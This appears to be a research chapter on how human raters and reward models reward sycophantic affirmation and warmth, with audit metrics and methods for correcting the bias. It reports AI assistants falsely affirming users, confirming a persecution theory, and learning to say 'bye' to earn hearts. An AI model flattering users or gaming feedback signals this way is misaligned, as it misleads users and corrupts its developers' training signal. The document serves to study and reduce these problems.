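Matched pairs measure what tone adds when the verdict stays the same. To compare tone with affirmation, the experimenter has to vary both, as the four houseplant replies do. Each rater reads the plan and one randomly chosen reply, then scores the reply's quality. Here are some invented averages on a 7-point scale.

| | Candid | Affirming |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 5.2 | 5.6 |
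| Plain | 4.8 | 5.6 |

Warmth adds 0.4 to the candid reply's rating and nothing to the affirming reply's, so its average effect of 0.2 matches neither case. Affirmation adds 0.8 when the reply is plain and 0.4 when it is warm. The difference between the two effects of warmth, −0.4, is called the interaction. In this example, warmth makes up for half of the rating lost through candour, which an experimenter who reported only the averages would miss.

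Published regressions that include the interaction often give the effect of affirmation for plain replies only, so a reader could mistake that effect, 0.8, for the average, which is 0.6. An interaction is also harder to estimate than an average effect. With the same number of people, its margin of error is twice as large, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many people.

Because the plan loses money, any ratings that put the affirming replies ahead are wrong. The warm and candid reply, however, might deserve a higher rating than the plain and candid one.

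### Affirmation in other people's quarrels and one's own

The largest experiments of this kind are about personal conflicts instead of business plans. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three of them, with 2,405 participants in all, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Their 2025 preprint of the same title covers two of the three, with 1,604 participants, and its appendix gives detailed results for tone.

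Cheng and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 AI models affirm what users have done. On general requests for advice, the models affirmed the user's action in an average of 87% of the replies that clearly took a side, according to figures in the preprint. People who had answered the same requests did so in 39%. The journal version gives the gap as 48%, but it is 48 percentage points, so the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. These figures exclude most of the models' replies, which took no clear side. In another test, the models sided with the user in 51% of disputes where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

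In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined they had written one of four posts from that forum. In one post, a man tells relatives about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Each participant read a reply saying either that the writer was in the wrong or that he wasn't. Half the replies were neutral in style, and half sounded like a close friend. Participants then rated the reply and reported how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

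The second experiment, which appears only in the journal version, reused the neutral replies with 801 new people. Some were told that another person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable. Both were also told to stay polite, respectful and empathic, so their tone should have been about the same.

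The table shows the effect of affirmation on the average answers. The last two rows come from the preprint, and the first column gives results for replies in the neutral style.

| | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
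| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | – | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.83 | – | +0.61 |

Participants gave all these answers on 7-point scales. They gave higher marks to the replies that left them less willing to apologise. The journal version reports higher quality ratings for affirming replies in all three experiments, so the finding doesn't depend on a single set of participants.

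The 0.46 from the live chat may overstate how much users prefer affirmation to honest judgment. The critical chatbot had instructions to find fault whatever the user had done, so someone who had behaved well would have had good reason to give it a low mark. The imagined conflicts are a fairer test of unearned affirmation because the forum had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, although a forum's verdict is less certain than a loss of £2 a box. But participants there were reading about someone else's behaviour and may have wanted validation less than the writer would.

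### What "tone made no difference" covers

In their *Science* article, Cheng and colleagues say that style had no significant effect on two outcomes, how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. Press coverage suggested more broadly that tone had no effect. The Decoder, for instance, reported that a machine-neutral tone made no difference. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to prevent the harm. That conclusion is about what affirmation does to users, so it doesn't establish whether raters reward warmth.

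The preprint's appendix does cover rated quality. The figures below come from adding up the coefficients that Cheng and colleagues report there. Each is the difference from the plain and candid reply.

| Reply | Rated quality | Would use again | Moral trust | Feeling in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and candid | +0.26 | +0.23 | +0.41 | +0.15 |
| Plain and affirming | +0.64 | +0.83 | +0.61 | +2.07 |
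| Warm and affirming | +0.48 | +0.49 | +0.39 | +2.15 |

Moral trust is a combined score for qualities such as being truthful, considerate and genuine. Warmth raised the quality rating of candid replies by 0.26 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.59) and lowered that of affirming replies by 0.16. Its average effect across both was about 0.05 (interval roughly −0.19 to 0.29), smaller than affirmation's average effect of 0.42. The preprint's main text gives a larger effect for affirmation, 0.64, because that figure covers only the neutral style.

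The evidence is much less settled for candid replies. The interval includes zero, but it also includes an effect nearly as large as that of affirmation in plain replies. Detecting a true effect of 0.26 with 80% power would take about 670 readers for each of the two candid replies, and this experiment had about 200. Developers who want an assistant to be both kind and honest need to know how raters treat the warm and candid reply.

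Warmth may also help most when the news is bad. Among warm replies, affirmation raised rated quality by only 0.22 and did not raise moral trust. The interaction was statistically significant for moral trust (−0.63, with an interval from −1.16 to −0.10) and barely so for willingness to use the AI again. For rated quality, it was suggestive at best (−0.42, with an interval from −0.90 to 0.05). An appendix table marks the quality interaction as significant, but the standard error beside it implies a p-value of about 0.09. With six outcomes tested, one or two borderline results could easily be due to chance.

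The warm and plain replies may also have differed in content. GPT-4o rewrote each plain reply once to make it warm, and nobody rewrote the result back. In the pregnancy example, the plain and candid reply calls the man's actions "poorly thought out" and suggests that such insensitivity may be why his sister-in-law isn't close to the family. The warm version leaves out that suggestion, says the announcement "might have felt a bit insensitive" and adds that he probably meant no harm. Readers who preferred it may have been responding to the milder verdict. The warm style also included greetings, informal language and a heart emoji, so the experiment tested a friendly, human-like manner more than expressed regard alone.

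Even with these doubts, the results are a clear warning about tone control. The reply with the highest quality rating was plain and affirming. If a developer removed the effect of warmth from its scores entirely, that reply would still outscore the candid one, and the assistant would still learn to tell people they were right.

### A friendly chatbot with the wrong answer

A friendly tone may sway someone who has no idea of the answer more easily than a reader who already has a view about a family quarrel. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each person used either a warm or a neutral chatbot that answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

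People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral. Yazan and colleagues call this influence subconscious and suggest that it works through uncertainty. Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots. Some people checked every answer, regardless of the chatbot's manner, and others never did.

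The experiment produced about 300 responses to wrong answers in each group. In a simple comparison, the gap between the groups would have to be at least about 8 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and larger if each person's three responses tended to agree. Six trivia questions are a narrow basis for conclusions about search in general. The experiment needs repeating with more questions before a developer relies on the size of the effect.

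Yazan and colleagues' result is compatible with the results on personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt about behaviour they could judge for themselves, and their interval for the effect of warmth on candid replies, −0.16 to 0.47, does not rule out a modest effect. Yazan and colleagues measured whether people accepted a factual claim that most of them couldn't judge without looking it up. Tone could easily matter more for such claims.

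The difference affects how a developer should use raters. If warm wording makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, raters who don't know the subject may mark a warm error as correct, even if they give no credit for warmth itself. Agreeing with a chatbot is different from rating its quality, so someone still has to test whether the effect carries over to ratings. An experimenter could repeat the six-question design with many more questions, asking for a quality score after each answer and again after revealing the correct one. If the warm chatbot's wrong answers score higher only before the reveal, the extra marks come from raters believing them, whereas a higher score that remains afterwards means raters are rewarding the warmth itself.

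## Auditing and correcting a reward model

A reward model learns its raters' mistakes along with their good judgment, so a developer should check its scores for a tone bonus before using them to train an assistant. Scoring an answer takes a fraction of a second, and the same answer gets the same score every time, so once a developer has written thousands of matched pairs, testing them takes little extra work.

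### Skew and miscalibration

The double-rewriting method RATE can supply the matched pairs. For each pair, Δ*s* is the warm version's score minus the plain version's. Skew is the share of the *N* pairs in which that difference is positive:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\Delta s_i > 0)$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and for 0 when it is false. People then vote on a sample of the same pairs, and *h* is 1 if most of them chose the warm version and 0 if they didn't. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree:

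$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\,\mathbb{1}(\Delta s_i > 0) - h_i\,\right|$$

An audit needs to measure both skew and miscalibration, because the model's skew can match the raters' even when they disagree on individual pairs. Suppose the majority prefers the warm version in 50 of 100 pairs, and the model also scores the warm version higher in 50. Miscalibration is 0% if these are the same 50 pairs, 100% if they are the other 50, and about 50% if the model's choices are unrelated to the raters'.

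Low miscalibration is desirable only where the majority's preference is a good guide. Cheng and colleagues' readers rated replies higher when they wrongly took a user's side. A reward model that matched those readers' preferences would have low miscalibration but would train the assistant to be sycophantic. When one version falsely tells the user that a plan is sound, the skew should be 0%, whatever the raters chose. When the versions differ only in tone, the tone policy sets the target, such as a skew of about 50% where warmth is optional.

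### Measuring praise in errors

Skew counts wins and ignores their size. A model that added 0.01 to the score of every warm answer would have a skew of 100% and do almost no harm. Points are also hard to compare between models because each model has its own scale. Two reward models from the same developer, Skywork, had average gaps of 4.36 and 9.15 points between the better and the worse answer in a large test. A 0.4-point bonus for praise would be about 9% of the average gap in the first model and 4% in the second.

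A more useful measure compares the effect of praise on the score with the effect of correcting an error. To find the latter, the developer writes a second set of pairs in which tone stays fixed and one version corrects an error in the other. In a hypothetical case where praise adds 0.4 to a score on average and correcting an error adds 0.6, praise raises the score two thirds as much as correcting an error does.

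At that rate, a plain correct answer still scores higher than a flattering wrong one, but only by 0.2. In the idealised training formula, with a β of 10 and two answers that start out equally likely, the trained model would give the flattering wrong answer 12% of the time, compared with about 0.2% if praise added nothing to the score. If a second compliment added another 0.4, the wrong answer would score higher than the correct one.

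The estimated exchange rate can have a wide margin of error. Suppose the standard deviation across pairs is 1.0 for the effect of praise and 1.2 for the effect of correcting an error. With 200 pairs of each kind, the 95% interval for the exchange rate runs from about 0.37 to 0.96, and with 1,000 of each, it narrows to about 0.53 to 0.80.

The average effect of praise can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a correct answer scores 0.6 more than a wrong one, and praise adds 0.2 to correct answers and 0.6 to wrong ones. The average effect is 0.4, but a wrong answer with praise scores the same as a correct answer without it. The developer should therefore measure the effect of praise separately for correct and wrong answers. The developer should also state which errors each exchange rate covers, because a misspelt plant name is less serious than a missed £2 loss. Affirmation needs its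 own rate, measured by comparing replies that have the same tone but different verdicts.

### What *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found

Bharadwaj and colleagues audited four reward models and three general-purpose language models used as judges. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they used RATE to produce 100 pairs of answers in which one version had more of the feature. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Paid raters in the United States and Britain judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions were about language research.

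Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5%, while people chose it in 20.9%.

The result for jargon shows how such a leaning can start. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. A different group of raters mostly rejected jargon in matched pairs, where it was nearly the only difference. The training answers with jargon may have been better for other reasons. A model trained on those votes could have learned to reward the jargon itself, and a model could learn to reward praise in the same way.

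For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time. The language models used as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

Removing ties and split votes left 85 sycophancy pairs. The margin of error on a 50% share of 85 pairs is about 11 points, so the true human figure could be from 39% to 61%. Even with that margin, there is a clear gap between people and the language-model judges, but the sample is too small to show that the reward models' leaning matches the human figure to within a few points.

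The votes on individual pairs are even less informative. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an agreement score that implies the three raters were unanimous on only about 22% of those 85 pairs, compared with 25% for three people tossing coins. Whether the raters were indifferent or had strong and opposite tastes, another three people would often have produced a different majority. The reward models' miscalibration of 40.6% on these pairs is therefore hard to interpret. When the human share is 50%, a model that chose independently of the raters would score 50%, and 40.6% on 85 pairs is barely distinguishable from that.

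The study also can't show whether models or people reward praise. The instruction for the flattering version was to make the answer more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without going over the top. Every question expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A rewrite might say that it's easy to see why someone would feel that way, which comes close to regard, or that much modern art really is lazy, which is affirmation. The raters' 50% could come from liking one kind of rewrite and disliking the other. Because most of these questions have no correct answer, the pairs also don't show whether flattery can make up for an error.

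### When the flattering answer is also the worse one

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a test closer to that question, called JudgeBiasBench. It starts from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. A language model removes a feature such as flattery from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. A stronger model then checks each edited pair, and the researchers drop the pair if that model's choice no longer matches the original human preference. In the remaining pairs, the worse answer has the more appealing manner.

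The measure is the share of correct rankings that the edit overturns:

$$\text{Bias sensitivity} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly before the edit and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs ranked correctly before the edit}}$$

Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models on nine such features. Two of the tests concern tone. The sycophancy test, with 295 pairs, covers agreeing with users and flattering them, and the sentiment test, with 397 pairs, covers emotional wording. The table compares these two with the tests for length and formatting.

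| Feature added to the worse answer | Lowest of seven models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wording | 4.7% | 14.9% | 10% |
| Agreement or flattery | 10.5% | 20.5% | 16% |
| Length | 12.5% | 38.2% | 25% |
| Attractive formatting | 20.4% | 50.2% | 36% |

In six of the seven models, emotional wording overturned fewer rankings than agreement and flattery did. That fits the experiments on people, where affirmation had a larger average effect on ratings than warmth. But neither the benchmark nor the experiments isolate expressed regard for the user. In the benchmark's example of emotional wording, "wonderful and exciting" describes the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, not the user.

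These percentages probably overstate the bias, because rewriting also changes scores at random. Across all nine features, the edits made 288 of one Skywork model's correct rankings wrong and 243 of its wrong rankings correct. The model's bias sensitivity was 11.4%, but its accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points. A developer who uses this measure should count changes in both directions.

The test is needed even when a reward model's general accuracy is known. Two of the reward models each ranked 83% of the unedited pairs correctly, but the edits overturned 11.4% of the correct rankings for one and 23.3% for the other.

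Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a judge in both studies. It was among the three judges that chose the agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, but agreement and flattery overturned only 8.1% of its correct rankings in JudgeBiasBench. These findings are compatible because a small bonus for agreement decides nearly every pair when nothing else separates the answers, but rarely matters when one answer is clearly better. A judge can therefore have a high skew and a low exchange rate, and a developer who measured only skew would overestimate the problem.

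### Training on pairs in which praise loses

Once an audit finds a bonus for praise, the most direct remedy is to show the model more examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues call their version counterfactual data augmentation. For praise it would work as follows:

1. Take the original training pairs and find those in which neither answer contains praise.
2. Ask a language model to add praise to the losing answer and change nothing else.
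3. Add the new pair to the training data, with the original winner still winning.
4. Train the reward model further on the enlarged set.

They did this for each of their five features, using 500 new pairs for sycophancy and 750 to 1,000 for each of the others. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

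Jargon and vagueness account for most of that improvement. For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The 95% interval for the change runs from −11.0 to +18.7 points, so the training may have helped, harmed or done nothing. Skew fell by 7.9 points, with an interval from −22.8 to +6.9. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise in miscalibration to overcorrection, since the models had already scored the agreeable version higher slightly less often than people chose it, and the new pairs lowered that rate further.

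This happens because praise appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs. The model can always improve its predictions by lowering the score for praise further, and none of these pairs limits the penalty. Suppose the winner is better by 1 point on merit, and *g* is the score the model gives to praise. The training loss on the pair is then −log σ(1 − *g*), which is 0.31 when *g* is 0, 0.13 when *g* is −1 and 0.05 when *g* is −2.

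Adding a mirror image of each pair would fix this. In the second copy, the same praise goes on the winner, and the loss for the two copies together is

$$L(g) = -\log\sigma(1 - g) - \log\sigma(1 + g)$$

This is lowest, at 0.63, when *g* is 0, and is 0.82 when *g* is −1 or +1. The pairs then teach the model to ignore praise instead of penalising it. Where the tone policy requires warmth, the developer can add pairs in which the warm version wins. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't try mirrored pairs, so their sycophancy result isn't evidence against using such pairs.

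Causal training methods such as CROME extend the same idea by aiming to teach a reward model which differences between answers should change a score. For tone, a developer could combine pairs that differ only in content, labelled with the better answer, and pairs that differ only in tone, labelled as ties. To label the pairs, someone has to decide what counts as merit. Labelling a kind reply and a curt one as a tie would be right for a code review but wrong for the woman whose father has died.

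### Subtracting a penalty, or giving tone its own score

A developer who doesn't want to retrain the model can subtract a fixed amount from the score of every warm answer. This applies tone control to single answers, and it has the same weakness when the bonus for warmth varies between kinds of request. If praise adds 0.7 to the score in personal conversations and 0.1 in code reviews, subtracting the average of 0.4 leaves a bonus of 0.3 in the conversations and a penalty of 0.3 in the reviews. A pooled audit with equal numbers of both would show an average bonus of zero, so the developer needs to report each kind of request separately.

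The penalty also applies only to warmth that the labeller detects. If it detects "What a great question" but misses a compliment in the last line, training will favour putting compliments there.

A developer can also give the reward model a separate term for each feature. Oprea and Bâra score an answer from its text and four measured quantities: length, toxicity, whether it refuses, and how similar it is to the user's message. None of these quantities captures praise or warmth, but a developer could add a tone label as a fifth, fit the model to the votes, and set the tone term to zero when scoring answers for training.

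That would probably remove only part of the bonus. The model also receives the text, including the kind opening, so training can attribute some of the effect of warmth to the text instead of the tone term. Oprea and Bâra found that their extra features improved predictions of which answer raters had chosen, from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This improvement doesn't show that the model is less biased, because the votes it predicts are themselves biased.

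ODIN, a 2024 method, separates length from quality in the reward model's final layer, so that the developer can train the assistant on the quality score alone. Length suits this approach because a program can count words exactly, whereas warmth needs a labeller. If warm answers in the training data were also better, removing everything that correlates with warmth from the quality score would also remove some merit.

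### Editing a finished model

A reward model turns each answer into a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, *h*. It multiplies each number by the matching weight in a second list, *w*, and adds up the results to get the score. Some methods change only this scoring step. They look for a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to an unwanted feature, and stop the score from depending on that direction.

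Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, find the direction by averaging *h* over answers with the feature, averaging it over answers without it, and taking the difference. They scale the result to length 1, call it *p*, and remove that component from every answer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Removing *p* from *w* instead would give the same scores.

The method reduced length bias. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs of answers to school maths problems, one wrong and one correct, with the correct answer either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. An older model scored the padded answers too highly. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to reduce the preference for long answers, penalised padding, and more often ranked the wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was padded. Removing the length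 direction narrowed the gap between padded and shorter answers in both cases, without lowering accuracy on the shorter ones. Developers correcting for tone could overcorrect in the same way without noticing.

Fein and colleagues count sycophancy among the biases that are hard to correct this way. They suggest that such features are entangled with signs of quality and with one another, so removing a single direction tends to redirect the bias instead of eliminating it.

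As an invented example of entanglement, suppose *h* contains only two numbers, merit and warmth, and the model weights them 1.0 and 0.5. If the developer finds the pure warmth direction, (0, 1), the edit leaves weights of 1.0 and 0, as intended. But if the warm answers in the sample were also better, the developer might instead find the direction (0.6, 0.8). The edit then leaves weights of 0.4 and −0.3, so the model loses more than half of its sensitivity to merit and starts to penalise warmth. Matched pairs reduce this risk because they hold merit fixed while the developer looks for the direction.

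### BiasReducer

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds two steps to this kind of editing: choosing how far to edit, and choosing which features to edit for a given set of answers. The method covers seven features (length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy), but not warmth.

The method begins by training a small auxiliary network on the reward model's internal numbers. The network produces one value for each feature, which the researchers call *z*. Measurements of the text, such as word counts, teach it what to track, and for most features rewritten answers teach it which way the value should move. The method then computes how *h* varies with *z* over a large collection of answers, which gives a direction *C*, and changes the weights:

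$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

The number λ sets the strength of the edit. When λ is 1, the score no longer depends on that direction. For each feature, the method picks the λ that changes scores the most while lowering accuracy on held-out human preferences by no more than 2 percentage points.

Given a new set of answers, the method ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much each edit would change the scores, without knowing which answers people preferred. One version applies the top-ranked edit, and another combines up to four. The table shows how often, on average, five reward models ranked the better answer first. RRM, the comparison method, trains the model further on additional pairs.

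| Test | Original | Further training with RRM | BiasReducer, up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven features | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The gains are large, but in all three tests the better answer has less of the appealing style. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred an answer that was shorter and no more heavily formatted. A model that ignored the content and always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The tests therefore don't show whether a model ignores style or penalises it, and the method allows such penalties, because any λ above 1 reverses the original leaning. For one reward model on Arena-StyleConflict, the method applied a length edit with a λ of 1.5, which turns the original bonus for that direction into a penalty half as large.

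The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. Liu and colleagues don't give separate accuracy figures for JudgeBiasBench's sycophancy and sentiment tests. When they applied only the sycophancy edit everywhere, one reward model gained between 3 and 11.5 points on the three tests, while another lost about 1 point on each. A correction that works on one model may fail on another, so each model needs its own audit.

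They also trained two small assistants with one of the reward models, before and after editing it. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the assistants' replies to 100 new prompts.

| Assistant | Reward model | Sycophantic replies | Quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 6% | 4.24 |
| | Original | 8% | 4.29 |
| | Edited | 4% | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 6% | 3.85 |
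| | Original | 11% | 4.02 |
| | Edited | 3% | 4.01 |

This is more informative than a ranking test because it measures what the assistants wrote. Both became more sycophantic with the original reward model and less so with the edited one, and their judged quality did not fall. But each percentage point is one reply, so a difference between 8 replies and 4 could easily be chance, and one between 11 and 3 is borderline. The judge also counted flattery and unwarranted agreement as one fault, so we can't tell which the edit reduced, and nobody measured whether the replies had become colder.

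### How a failed correction shows in the audit

After a correction, the developer should repeat the audit. The invented results below are for requests where the policy makes warmth optional. The last column comes from pairs of replies with the same tone, in which one falsely tells users they are right and the other is candid.

| Result of the correction | Reward for praise | Reward for correcting an error | Exchange rate | False affirmation beats candour |
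|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction yet | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Works as intended | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Makes the assistant cold | −0.30 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 35% |
| Removes merit | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Moves the bias to affirmation | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 60% |

An overcorrected reward model penalizes praise and, on these requests, has a skew well below 50%. An assistant trained on its scores would learn to leave out kind words even when they do the user no harm. This does the most damage on requests that call for warmth, so the audit also needs pairs from those requests, such as a warm reply and an equally accurate plain one to someone who is grieving. If the reward model scores the plain reply higher, the correction has gone too far.

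A loss of merit is easy to miss. In the table, the reward for praise falls by three quarters, which looks like success, but the reward for being right falls just as much. The exchange rate between the two reveals the problem because it hasn't changed. Training with a β four times as large would also leave that balance unchanged. Experts' blind grades for a sample of answers can confirm the loss.

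Correcting a reward model's bias toward praise can shift the bias to features that can accompany praise in the training data, such as agreement, exclamation marks or repeating the user's own phrases. The figures for praise will then look perfect, so the developer can find the new bias only by auditing features that the correction didn't target. These should always include agreement, since it is the feature most likely to do harm.

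The repeat audit should use new pairs, preferably written by a different language model. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both their added training pairs and their test pairs. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's compliments may learn to recognise GPT-4o's phrasing and still reward praise that is worded differently.

Matched pairs also test only the features that someone thought to include. To look for others, the developer can have an assistant write 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, then pick out the highest-scoring answer to each prompt before and after the correction. Liu and colleagues ran this test and found that the share of winners that were needlessly long fell from 64% to 55% for one assistant and from 72% to 57% for the other, with little change in quality. To check tone, people should read the winners without knowing whether each one won before or after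 the correction, and note every compliment, reassurance and false claim. If the new winners no longer contain compliments but more often include false claims that a bad plan is sound, the correction has made the reward model worse.

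## Using thumbs-up data, live tests and return visits

Once people are using an assistant, its developer no longer has to rely on paid raters. Users rate some answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer can also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a random group of users and compares their responses with those of people using the old one, or count how many users return the next day or week. These signals cost little and come from real requests. But users choose whether to rate, often rate answers about their own lives, and usually rate before they know how the advice turned out. These conditions can favour pleasing answers over helpful ones.

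### Who presses the button

Most answers get no rating. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers in their sample, who had each made more than ten requests, rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%). These ratings appeared in 2% of conversations. Users of Meta's general chatbot can respond to a message with a heart, called a Love Reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of messages, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

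People rated more often on BlenderBot 3, a public research chatbot. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed conversations from August to November 2022 that users had agreed to share. In that period 31% of users gave feedback, but they rated only about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages.

These studies reveal more about which conversations attract ratings than about who the raters are. BlenderBot's users pressed thumbs-up on 2.6% of its messages in ordinary conversations and 1.5% in hostile or provocative ones. On Meta's chatbot, hearts are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bond with the AI. A developer who trains a model on hearts is therefore relying mostly on conversations in which people may want warmth, and the model could carry that warmth into other tasks, such as spreadsheet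 work.

Tone may also affect who rates an answer. Suppose a plain answer satisfies 70% of users. One in 200 of the satisfied users presses thumbs-up, and one in 50 of the dissatisfied users presses thumbs-down, so 37% of the ratings are positive. A warmer version satisfies the same 70%, but its friendly ending prompts three times as many satisfied users to press thumbs-up, which raises the share of positive ratings to 64%.

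Xu and colleagues checked what the ratings show about quality by asking three crowdworkers to judge each message in a sample.

| User's rating of the message | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

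Crowdworkers approved of messages with a thumbs-up only 7 points more often than unrated ones, and of messages that users called off topic 44 points less often. A thumbs-down was therefore more informative about merit than a thumbs-up, although crowdworkers still approved of about half of disliked messages. The faults they could report included nonsense and repetition but not factual errors, so the table doesn't show whether users notice when a chatbot is wrong.

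### High ratings for conversations that may mislead

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users and finds substantial growth in conversations about health and mental health, and in people treating ChatGPT as a companion.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's own values with the assistant's judgments, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases are rare, and Anthropic puts them at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Where a conversation could distort beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, a form of affirmation that an assistant can give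 with or without warmth. One example was answering a user's theory of persecution with "CONFIRMED".

The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but those who had taken on the assistant's value judgments, or acted on its advice against their own values, gave ratings well below average. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

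This looks like the fall in satisfaction that Liang and colleagues found when shoppers learned how their purchases had turned out. But part of the difference comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified the cases. The signs of harm to values or actions often included regret, and people who express regret are likely to give low ratings. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, because they suggest that users can't mark down an error they haven't noticed.

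The study can't show that sycophancy caused the high ratings. Nobody saw an alternative reply, and people who seek validation may give higher ratings in general. The pattern did hold across every subject area, so a mix of popular and unpopular topics doesn't explain it. The researchers also didn't separate kind wording from agreement, so the results are a warning about affirmation and deference more than about warmth.

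The mix of rated conversations can also change. The share with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why. One possibility is that models made fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer users complained about them and personal conversations became a larger share of the ratings. A developer who retrains on recent thumbs ratings every few months could therefore reward something different each time without changing its method.

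### Meta trains on hearts

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a developer puts a live signal into training. They took a million replies from Meta's chatbot, a tenth of which had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict the probability *p* of a heart. For each reply, *y* is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not, and training minimises

$$-\big[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

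Bradley-Terry training compares two answers to the same message, so the user's mood and the stage of the conversation are the same for both. In the heart data, each reply comes from a different user and conversation. Users often gave hearts as they were leaving, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. A user who got what they came for may give the assistant's goodbye a heart because they were satisfied with the conversation before it. The reward model can then learn that saying goodbye earns hearts.

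Han and colleagues tested whether single ratings could replace pairs by splitting the pairs in an Anthropic dataset. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the preferred answer. The result is encouraging for the formula, but paid raters had judged those pairs, so the test didn't include users who choose when to rate.

The researchers then trained three versions of an assistant, using the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but a different weight for hearts in each. They compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million messages per version.

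| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a 28% increase means about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The 95% interval for that increase is about 19% to 37%, and for the smaller increase it is about 1% to 19%. Only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful, so the losses in helpfulness that Han and colleagues describe as 4% and 16% are better read as gaps of 0.07 and 0.25. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these gaps mean that the version trained without hearts would win about 52% of comparisons with the version that gave hearts less weight, and about 56% with the version that gave them the most.

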